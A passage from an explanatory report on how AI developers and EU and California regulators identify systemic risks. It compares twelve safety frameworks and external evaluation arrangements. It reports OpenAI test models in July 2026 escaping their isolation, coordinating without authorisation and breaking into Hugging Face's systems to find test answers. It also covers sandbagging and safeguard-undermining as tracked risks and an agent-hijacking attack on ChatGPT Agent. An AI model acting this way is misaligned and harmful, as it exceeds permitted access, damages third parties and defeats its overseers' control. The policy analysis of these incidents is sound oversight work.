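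Developers can also decline to sign the Code. A company that does so has not promised to assess the four specified risks, and the articles of the Act do not name them. But Recital 110 mentions CBRN risks, offensive cyber capabilities and problems of control, so the company would find it hard to argue that these were irrelevant. Declining to sign probably makes little practical difference. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects companies either to sign or to comply with the Code's three chapters in another way.

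### How the Commission can correct a list

The AI Office can't act on a risk the developer left out until it notices the omission. Its main source is the developer's own report on the model and its risk assessment, which signatories of the Code must submit before they put the model on the market. The AI Office can object, but under the Code the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable and whether to go ahead.

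Others can also alert the AI Office. The European Commission says it has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with developers, and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. According to Mondaq, these downstream companies have a legal right to complain if a developer fails to deal with systemic risks, and a well-supported complaint can be the basis for an inquiry. The software firm that turned a general model into a recruiting tool could therefore report a hazard that the developer had left out. Members of the public can also file complaints, but the Commission describes their tool as one for complaints about AI systems, so it may be of limited use for complaints about the underlying model.

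Under Article 90, the Scientific Panel can send a "qualified alert", after which the Commission can classify a model as one with systemic risk, as the European Commission's *Article 51* explains. The Commission can also classify a model on its own initiative. The developer then has to assess the model's systemic risks, even if it had assumed the rules did not apply to it.

Suppose the AI Office suspects that the developer of the photo-editing model was wrong to drop intimate images. The Act gives it several steps, which become more forceful:

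- **A conversation.** The AI Office calls technical compliance dialogues its first tool of choice, according to the European Commission, and has held them with developers since 2025 to improve how they assess systemic risks. It could simply ask why the risk is missing, and the developer might put it back.
- **A request for information (Article 91).** The AI Office can demand documents and any further information it needs to judge compliance with Article 55. As Mondaq explains, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines for false or incomplete answers. Here it could ask for the comparison between the model and older image tools.
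- **An evaluation (Article 92).** If the information is insufficient, the AI Office can get access to the model and test it. At this point it no longer depends on the developer's choice of what to measure.
- **Measures (Article 93).** The Commission can require the developer to correct a failure or reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model, reports etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

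The Commission can in effect add a risk to the developer's list without rewriting it, for example by ordering the company to make the model refuse requests for intimate images.

It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage is the higher figure when turnover exceeds €500 million, so the maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million.

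These powers go further than those of a notified body, which can refuse a certificate but cannot fine the manufacturer or order a recall. But a notified body must examine a class III dermal filler before anyone can buy it. The AI Office does not have to check each model, so an omission may go unnoticed until someone complains or something goes wrong.

The AI Office also needs enough staff to notice hazards that developers leave out of their reports. It has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for that unit and 200 for implementing the whole Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that also found the planned staffing inadequate and called for at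 least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Forty specialists can probably read the reports of a dozen developers, but looking for omitted hazards would take much more of their time because they would have to study the models themselves.

The Commission seems to recognise this problem. According to etailment, the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on what developers tell it, and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this work. The AI Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

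Data on the real-world use and behaviour of models could also reveal hazards that nobody wrote into a scenario, provided that the developer shares it. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes a meeting of the Code's signatories on 17 July at which the AI Office discussed how such data could feed into risk assessments.

### The first requests

The AI Office first used its formal powers in late August 2026, but sources disagree about the day. Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August and Mondaq to 29 August. The later date cannot be right for all the requests, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received them. The 29th was a Saturday, and The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) mentions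 that Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, which may explain the discrepancy.

Accounts of the requests' contents also differ. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety, security, independent external evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Borak describes a single group of more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia that received questions about both safety and training. Mätzler adds that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. It is therefore unclear how many companies had to explain how they handle systemic risks.

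The requests followed several incidents in which AI models had broken into other companies' systems. According to cash.ch, Virkkunen later said that the risks were currently mainly in cybersecurity, but warned that powerful models might one day help someone develop biological weapons. The Code already requires developers to include both risks on their lists. The published accounts give no example of the AI Office telling a developer to add a risk missing from its list, though it could have done so privately in a compliance dialogue.

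The requests are a preliminary step and do not mean that a company has broken the law. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, according to Arab48. Until the Commission decides a case, nobody can say how much freedom a developer has in practice under Measure 2.1.

### Laws outside the EU

Legislators can also define the harm themselves, as California did in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53). The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the law's duties are tied to "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents". It cites a comparison by Gomez and colleagues, which found that neither term has a direct counterpart in the EU regime.

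When a statute defines the risks, developers have less room to argue about which ones count, and a company cannot exclude a risk by pointing out that weaker models create it too. But no developer has to consider risks outside the definition. Non-consensual intimate images, for example, would be hard to fit within the statute's definition of a catastrophe, however many people they hurt. Under the EU's approach, a careful developer might at least keep them on its list of risks.

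Gomez and colleagues also found gaps in incident reporting. There was no way to combine related incidents that were individually too small to report, no duty to report near misses, and no way to escalate a case on the grounds that its harm would be irreversible. These gaps affect which risks are identified later, as well as the response to past incidents. If a model helps with two hundred small frauds, each below the reporting threshold, the regulator may never see the pattern.

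Most countries do not host a company that builds the most advanced models, but they still face the risks. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty such jurisdictions, including the EU. They read the primary legal texts and recorded each provision on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibited practices and incident reporting, noting where a jurisdiction had none. Their paper is a working draft with data up to 30 July 2026 and does not cover the United States.

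Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22 per cent of all the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Many have set up bodies that can evaluate AI, but almost none of these bodies can act on what they find. If one finds a hazard that the developer missed, it can usually do little more than publish the finding and hope that the developer responds.

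The prohibitions follow a similar pattern, addressing what people do with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. For example, a ban on using AI for fraud applies once somebody commits fraud with it, and does not require the developer to find out beforehand how well its model can deceive people.

Developers might still apply the EU's rules in these countries. Schwab and colleagues cite Iradukunda's argument that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that a separate version for each market would cost so much that signatories will use the European one everywhere. But Christoph argues that a company can sell the same model worldwide and supply the full European documents only to European customers. Iradukunda may be right about the safety measures and Christoph about the documents. If a developer identifies a risk for the EU and trains the model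 to refuse dangerous requests, users in Kenya or Brazil will probably benefit too. But their governments may not see the list of risks or learn which ones the developer decided to leave out.

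## Which risks have developers listed, and which have they missed?

Developers list the severe risks of their models in safety frameworks, where they explain how they will respond to each. Most of the lists are short. Nearly all include biological weapons and cyberattacks, and about two-thirds include loss of control, but very few include manipulation. Harm to users' mental health is on none of the twelve lists that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has compared.

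METR proposed frontier safety frameworks in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve frameworks published by December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mistral AI was among the companies that had promised a framework but not published one. DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither promised nor published one.

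Stelling and colleagues note that California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although nobody yet knows what counts as a violation.

### Twelve lists side by side

The table compares the frameworks with the four risks that the EU's Code specifies for every signatory. The entries come from METR's December 2025 comparison, except the third row, which comes from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. Automated AI research counts as a form of loss of control, as it does for Stelling and colleagues.

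| Framework | CBRN weapons | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation | Other risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Yes | Yes | Automated AI research | No | None |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical | Yes | AI self-improvement | No | None |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Misalignment, automated AI research | Yes | None |
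| Meta | Biological and chemical | Yes | No | No | None |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Advanced autonomy | No | None |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Automated AI research | No | None |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| NVIDIA | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Unlawful discrimination |
| Cohere | No | Malware, insecure code | No | No | Child sexual exploitation, unlawful discrimination |
| G42 | Biological | Yes | No | No | None |
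| Magic | Biological | Yes | Autonomous replication, automated AI research | No | None |
| Naver | Biochemical, as an example of misuse | Not named | Yes | No | None |

Some of these entries are already out of date. METR's *Published company policies* has Anthropic's policy at version 3.4, for example.

Eleven of the twelve companies list biological weapons in some form, and eleven list cyber offence. Eight list some kind of loss of control. In December 2025 only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA listed manipulation, and OpenAI added it in May 2026.

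Two companies can use the same heading to cover different risks. OpenAI's newer framework has a heading for all CBRN weapons, but the capability levels that would trigger stronger safeguards concern only biological and chemical ones. OpenAI says it cannot fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. This limit is reasonable for a private company, and it suggests that a government would be better placed to assess nuclear risks.

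The Code also gives signatories five broad types of risk to start from, which the frameworks cover much less evenly. A risk can belong to more than one type, so the sorting here is approximate.

| Type of risk in the Code | What the frameworks list | Examples in the Code that none of them lists |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | Biological and chemical weapons | Public mental health |
| Safety | Loss of control | – |
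| Public security | CBRN weapons, cyber offence | – |
| Fundamental rights | Discrimination (Cohere, NVIDIA), child sexual exploitation (Cohere) | Privacy |
| Society as a whole | Manipulation (Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, OpenAI) | Damage to the environment, concentration of power |

A company may work on a risk that its framework omits. Google DeepMind describes its framework as a complement to Google's other safety practices, and a developer may well have a privacy team that its framework never mentions. But most developers use the framework to set the capability levels that call for new safeguards, and nine of the twelve use it to state the conditions for halting a release. Risks handled elsewhere usually have no such levels or conditions.

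### How a risk fails to make the list

According to Stelling and colleagues, only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 gave more than a minimal reason for leaving risks out. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk: it should be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Neither explains why the risks it left out fail these criteria.

Under its own criteria, a developer could leave bad medical advice off its list even if the total number of injured patients were large. Suppose a chatbot tells one person in 100,000 to stop taking a medicine they need. This risk is plausible, measurable and severe for the patient. But people also got bad advice from websites and weaker chatbots, so the developer can argue that the risk is not net new. The harm also builds up over months instead of happening in one disaster.

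The "net new" test has much the same effect as the AI Act's condition that a systemic risk be specific to the most advanced models. Meta's highest threshold is similar because it applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. All three tests give more weight to new dangers than to old ones that have become more common.

Cohere was more explicit about why it left out nuclear and radiological weapons and autonomous AI. It argued that research on whether these capabilities will arise and cause harm is still immature and often lacks clear threat models. Cohere deserves some credit for saying so openly, but research on a new hazard is nearly always immature, so a company that consistently waited for mature research would add each hazard only after others had studied it.

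OpenAI's newer framework is a useful test of the Code because OpenAI wrote it partly to comply with the Code. It is also the public summary of the document that the Code requires. The Code leaves part of the analysis to signatories, and for that part OpenAI describes a process that draws on its own research and, where appropriate, on academics, industry bodies and governments. The published list contains only the four risks that the Code already required.

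OpenAI's definition may help to explain this. It covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. If chatbots contributed to 60 deaths in 60 different towns over a year, the total would exceed 50 but no single incident would. The word "including" leaves room for OpenAI to count such a case, although nothing on its list suggests that it has. The full version that OpenAI gives to the AI Office may be longer.

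### The 2025 study of risk identification

Stelling and colleagues graded all twelve frameworks on the same 65 criteria, which they based on established practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates developers' risk management.

A company scored 0 per cent on a criterion if its framework did not address it, 25 per cent if it gave sparse details, and 100 per cent if its approach was exemplary. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than commitments such as "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring, one of whom scored only governance, and two others reviewed all the results.

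The criteria fall into four groups, each with the same weight: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. For Anthropic, which had the highest overall score, the calculation is

(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 ≈ 34 per cent.

Cohere had the lowest overall score, 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Scores for risk identification ranged from 7 per cent (Cohere, Microsoft and Naver) to 32 per cent (OpenAI), with a median of 16 per cent.

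The developers did best at covering risks that researchers had already described. OpenAI scored 63 per cent on this criterion and Google DeepMind 43 per cent. OpenAI gained points for dividing the risks of autonomous models into more specific ones, such as a model deliberately underperforming in tests or undermining its safeguards.

Developers did less well at working out how a risk could lead to harm. Meta scored highest, at 41 per cent, because it publishes scenarios for each catastrophe it wants to prevent. In one of its biological weapons scenarios, a small group of people with little skill carries out complex laboratory work. No developer published estimates of how likely or severe its scenarios were, so outsiders cannot check why one risk received more attention than another.

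The companies scored lowest on searching for unknown risks. Nine of the twelve scored 0 per cent, and none scored more than 10 per cent. Amazon, G42 and NVIDIA mention that testing might reveal new risks, but no company promises to look for whole categories of risk that nobody has listed. The usual method would be open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers without a set topic.

Meta does somewhat better after release. It holds workshops and exercises to look for new threats and allows for "entirely new risk domains" in its assessments. But it adds a domain only if a model could carry out a threat scenario from start to finish, which Stelling and colleagues consider a high bar. Medical-device makers follow a stricter routine, because ISO 14971 requires them to check user reports for previously unidentified hazards.

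In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI committed to a dedicated workstream for finding new categories of risk and warned that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". The summary in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, also mentions a process for identifying unknown risks. By the time of the study, OpenAI's framework no longer contained such a commitment.

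These scores measure what companies promise in one document, which may differ from what they do. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research paper but got no credit for it, because the practice does not appear in its framework. xAI, by contrast, promised to publish evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without the usual report. Stelling and colleagues also set a deliberately high standard, based on industries that have had decades to develop their methods. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third overall.

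Small differences between companies' scores therefore mean little. Another team might easily have scored Anthropic, which got 26 per cent for risk identification, above OpenAI, which got 32. The result on unknown risks is more reliable because it depends mostly on whether a company has made a commitment at all, which anyone can check by reading the documents.

Later gradings are broader and harder to compare with this one. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, grades developers on much more than their frameworks. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, found a substantial gap between the top three companies and a group that included xAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The second group's weaknesses included incomplete safety frameworks. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports fuller frameworks from five developers, including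 Meta and xAI, but judges that they "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to decide. These complaints are mostly about enforcement, so a company could fix them all without adding to the three or four risks on its list.

### Persuasion: on the list, off it and back again

In 2023 OpenAI named persuasion as a severe risk, before the EU required anyone to do so. Its first Preparedness Framework rated a model "critical" if its content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a blog post on the later revision, other developers' frameworks did not list this risk.

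In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company described the new version as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". OpenAI said it removed persuasion because the framework covers only risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, which persuasion did not.

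Outsiders noticed at once that OpenAI's new framework no longer tracked persuasion. Fortune (2025) reported that the framework as a whole had split safety experts, several of whom praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but thought OpenAI should still track the risk. He also objected that OpenAI had not kept persuasion among its research categories, a lower tier for risks it still wants to study.

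Three months later the Code made harmful manipulation one of its four specified risks. OpenAI signed the Code, and on 28 May 2026 it published the Frontier Governance Framework, which lists manipulation again. OpenAI says it designed the framework to meet the Code and California's law, so the Code very probably explains the change. The criticism may also have contributed, but it had not led OpenAI to restore the category over the previous year.

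Manipulation came back without much analysis. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks, but is "still in the early stages" of developing an approach to manipulation. It publishes three capability levels for each of the others and none for manipulation, although the Code requires measurable levels for every specified risk. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release works better for influence operations than testing beforehand.

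This argument has some merit, because a single persuasive article may look harmless in a test, and only somebody who can see thousands of accounts posting similar articles would recognise a campaign. But OpenAI could monitor for campaigns and also test how persuasive a model is, so the argument is a better reason to add monitoring than to leave out persuasion testing.

OpenAI now has two lists of risks. The one it wrote for regulators includes manipulation, which its Preparedness Framework had dropped, but OpenAI (2026) still describes that framework as the foundation of its approach. Other companies may also have two lists. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, but Stelling and colleagues graded its older policy because they found it more comprehensive.

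Developers can also weaken their treatment of a risk while keeping it on the list. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of Google DeepMind's framework. The older version set one threshold at a substantial acceleration of AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The newer one refers only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". An outsider who learned that research was moving at two and a half times the 2020–2024 rate could have argued under the older version that the company had reached the threshold, but the newer wording makes that claim easier for the company to dispute.

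### An attack that began as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models that were supposed to have no internet access. The models got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The models also ran with weaker safeguards during these tests than the public versions have.

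Outsiders already knew about this kind of hazard. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. METR published them in its Frontier Risk Report on 19 May 2026, almost two months before the break-in (METR, *Featured Research*).

OpenAI also listed the hazard. In its May framework, loss of control includes a model evading its developer's controls, or doing something on its own that would be theft if a person did it. The highest level for cyber offence covers a model that can attack well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

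The first warning signs also appeared in late May, when a team inside OpenAI saw an agent communicating without authorisation and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July the company opened a security investigation into a related problem, but the leaders responsible did not understand how significant the communication was, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. The company linked its models to the attack the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July.

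About eight weeks passed between the first observation and OpenAI understanding what had happened, and the victim went public first. The people who had seen the warning signs needed a reliable way to reach the people who could stop the tests, and a longer list of risks would probably not have helped OpenAI. The FAA's knowledge of the 737 MAX's flight-control software was similarly scattered.

But the framework had two important gaps. Its levels for loss of control and cyber offence describe what "the model" can do, as if there were only one. In July, many agents meant to work separately shared discoveries and divided up the work, which made them more capable together than any was alone. OpenAI described its loss-of-control levels, except those for AI self-improvement, as exploratory, so it knew this part was unfinished.

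The other gap is harm that occurs before a model is released. OpenAI's framework applies to models it has released, but only "in some cases" to models it uses internally. That scope fits a law about products on the market, but a model can harm another company before its developer has decided whether to sell it.

### The argument over whether OpenAI had crossed its own line

Even after listing a risk, a developer has to recognise when a model has become dangerous enough to trigger its commitments. OpenAI had promised to halt development of any model that reached its "critical" level until it had specified suitable safeguards. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models…* that several outside experts thought the models in the Hugging Face incident had reached that level.

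Tyler Johnson, who founded a group that monitors AI companies, thought the models had reached the critical level on a plain reading of the framework. He added that this could be disputed, because that level requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was not clear that the flaws in this attack included the most serious kind. OpenAI did not answer the question directly at the time and pointed to its ongoing review.

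In February, critics had raised a related problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. They argued that because OpenAI had rated it a high cyber risk, the company's framework required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that it could. By July, OpenAI's models had reportedly worked on their own for days.

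The February dispute is perhaps the clearest case of an outside warning that came before the harm. OpenAI already had long-range autonomy on its list of tracked hazards, and the two sides disagreed about when it became real enough to act on.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after the incident OpenAI paused two weeks of training aimed at new releases, added monitoring throughout development and began to rewrite the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023. The company stressed that these changes were not simply a reaction to the incident. It had also found that Astra, a model it was about to release, might have reached the critical level for cybersecurity, so it is hard to say how much of the rewriting the incident caused.

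OpenAI's disclosure may also have helped Anthropic, which later found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests.

### What developers saw first

Developers sometimes see a hazard before outsiders can. In its investigation, OpenAI found rare cases during training in which agents worked out ways to collaborate without any tool for teamwork. It believes they carried this behaviour over from other training, in which agents were meant to work as a team. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this in a model that existed only inside the company. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, published an independent investigation on the same day as OpenAI's report, but they examined an incident that had already happened.

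Outsiders such as the research organisation RAND have also studied the risk of biological weapons, so identifying it did not depend on developers. But developers can test a model before adding safeguards. METR cites OpenAI's finding that versions of its deep research tool without safeguards were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping beginners to create known biological threats. A researcher who tried the public version might have seen only refusals.

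### How often do developers miss a hazard?

Nobody can calculate from these cases what share of hazards developers miss. Suppose a developer's models present 50 serious hazards and its list covers 40, so it has missed 20 per cent. If two of the ten missing hazards lead to public incidents, outsiders will learn about those two, but not about the other eight or the total of 50. Even the developer could not work out the real share, because it cannot count hazards it has not thought of.

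The known cases are also a biased sample. Successes are underreported because a hazard that a developer found early and fixed rarely makes the news. Some failures are underreported too, because slow or scattered harm is harder to notice than a break-in. Both of the main cases here involve OpenAI, but this is weak evidence that OpenAI is worse than its competitors. It has published a long account of the July incident, which gives critics more to find. It has also published several versions of its framework, so critics can see when it removes a risk, which they couldn't do with a company that had never published a list.

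The July incident shows that a hazard can cause harm even when the developer has listed it and outsiders have warned about it. The persuasion case shows that a developer can drop a risk that a regulator soon afterwards considers essential. Neither case shows how often such things happen.

The comparison of frameworks comes closer to a systematic measure, since it covers twelve companies and does not depend on accidents. Ten of the twelve did not list manipulation as a risk in December 2025. It is harder to tell whether each omission was a mistake, because a risk that matters for a popular chatbot may matter much less for a model that only writes code.

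Better incident records would make it easier to see which risks developers have missed. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log cases of agents misbehaving systematically and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work. If companies also recorded whether they had already listed each hazard, outsiders could at least count how many known incidents came from unlisted hazards.

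## What do external assessors of AI models do, and who sets their scope?

External assessors test what an AI model can do, look for harmful behaviour in it, or check whether its developer follows its own safety procedures. They can find hazards that the developer missed, but only in the areas they can examine. In most current arrangements, the developer helps set that scope.

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that researchers typically give a model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. An evaluator might record how far a model gets when asked to break into a copy of a company's network. If it gets far, the developer can train the public version to refuse such requests, and the evaluator can test whether the refusals hold. Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), told NPR that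 evaluations can inform a cycle of testing, fixing and more testing before a company decides on a release. But this cycle covers only the hazards that somebody has decided to test for.

### Four arrangements

In **contracted tests**, the developer usually chooses the hazard and brings in an outsider to examine it. For example, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and needs the company's approval to publish its findings. SecureBio might notice that the chapter overlooks a toxin, but its task does not include judging whether the report also needs a chapter on users' mental health.

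METR did a similar review of the section on the risks of automating AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 report. The section relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR assesses the section's major claims but says it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

**Government institutes** bring their own priorities, with national security prominent among them. OpenAI has voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI had spent more than a year evaluating the company's models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, among others.

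The two then extended the work to the security of OpenAI's products. CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, and later attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown vulnerabilities, and at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. But when it combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken remote control of the computers the agent could reach in that session, and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in.

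CAISI's choice of hazards depends on what the government wants to know, not on a developer's list. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the French institute INESIA advises evaluators with limited time to begin with the decision their work will inform. That is sensible advice for a small team, but it means that a slow, scattered harm may go untested for a long time if no ministry is about to make a decision on it.

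Independent researchers who work without the developer's consent choose which hazard to study, and usually see only what the public sees. Stelling and colleagues, for example, chose their own criteria for grading developers' safety frameworks. Others test the models themselves. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop at which Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind discussed attacks that make a model reveal personal information from its training data. He had no standard procedure for reporting such flaws, and it was unclear whom to tell when a flaw affected every company that used the model.

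The law may also influence which hazards independent researchers study. Harley Geiger, a speaker at the same workshop, said that legal protections for security testing need to extend to testing for bias, discrimination and other harms. Without that extension, a researcher who tests whether a model discriminates against job applicants could face more legal risk than one who tests whether hackers can break into it.

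Testing from outside also has technical limits. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) compares such testing to biology without a microscope, because the evaluator mostly relies on asking the model whether it is safe.

In **embedded evaluation**, the evaluator works inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and the two sides agree on the limits. METR has worked this way at Anthropic since October 2026.

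| Arrangement | Who chooses the hazards | Example | Access | Duration | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted test | Mostly the developer | SecureBio at Anthropic | Limited, for one chapter of a risk report | One review | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Government institute | The institute, within a voluntary agreement | CAISI at OpenAI | Early access to ChatGPT Agent, then the released version | More than a year for the partnership | OpenAI published an account of the findings |
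| Independent research | The researcher | Stelling and colleagues | Public documents | The researchers decide | The researchers decide |
| Embedded evaluation | The evaluator, within agreed limits | METR at Anthropic | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | An extended period | Anthropic has no veto but can require some redactions |

Some projects don't fit neatly into any of these rows. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and read evidence that the companies had not published. At all four companies it studied the same hazard, AI agents that intentionally cause harm inside the company that built them. That suggests METR chose the subject, although each company could decide which of its non-public evidence appeared in the report.

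### What the Code requires before release

Appendix 3.5 of the EU's *Code of Practice* requires signatories to invite outsiders to evaluate a model in addition to testing it themselves. This applies to each systemic risk that the developer has identified. A developer that lists only the four mandatory risks needs outside evaluations of those four. If it adds public mental health, it needs someone qualified to evaluate that as well, so a longer list means more work and expense.

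The evaluators must have significant expertise in the risk and experience of testing models. They must also protect confidential information. The developer gives them the same kind of resources as its own team, including computing power and adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, that access includes a version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days for testing is appropriate for most risks and methods.

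Like the developer's own testers, these evaluators can look for surprises within a listed risk. But if an evaluator testing for cyber offence notices that the model encourages a distressed user to stop eating, Appendix 3.5 does not oblige the developer to pay for two more weeks of work to investigate it. It also does not give the evaluator a right to publish the observation.

There are two exceptions, and either can leave a listed risk without an outside evaluation.

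One covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference is usually a model that has already been through the full risk assessment, or one that was on the market before the Code appeared. The developer must know it well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then qualifies for the exception if three things are true:

- The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario for the risk.
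- The new model scores no higher on simple tests of general and risk-specific capabilities, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

The developer makes all three judgements, and two of them depend on which scenarios it can foresee. Suppose a new model scores the same as the old one on hacking tests, but the company plans to run hundreds of copies together. If nobody at the company foresees that the copies could share discoveries and divide up an attack, it may conclude that no outside evaluation is necessary. OpenAI's agents collaborated in much this way when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A developer that overlooks a scenario may therefore not bring in the outside evaluator who could have pointed it out.

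The other exception applies when a developer cannot find a suitable evaluator. The developer must start looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If the search still fails, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. In its *Position Statement*, the think tank interface recommended a very similar rule, with outside assessment by default and an exemption only after a four-week search. It argued that certainty about demand would encourage new evaluation organisations to enter a young field.

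### What free access adds after release

Once a model is on the market, Measure 3.5 of the Code also requires the developer to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable public version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators must also get free access to the models' chains of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers), where these exist. The version with the fewest safeguards lets them look for hazards that the public version's refusals would hide.

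Evaluators also have stronger rights after a model's release than before it. If they follow certain rules, the developer may not retaliate against them, legally or technically, for their tests or for what they publish. The developer also may not delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

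The developer's list still matters because the Code defines this access in relation to each systemic risk the developer has identified. The developer also writes and publishes the criteria for choosing applicants. A psychologist could apply to study the effects of long conversations on teenagers, but if the developer had left mental health off its list, it could reply that the Code does not entitle her to access for that purpose. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too.

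She might have a better chance if she applied to study manipulation, a risk every signatory must assess. Measure 3.5 doesn't require evaluators to agree a test plan with the developer, so she could notice other effects while she worked. Her findings would become part of the developer's monitoring after release, which the developer has to consider the next time it identifies risks. This gives outsiders a way to get a risk onto the developer's list, but the process is slow and may begin after some teenagers have already been harmed.

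### Who counts as qualified and independent

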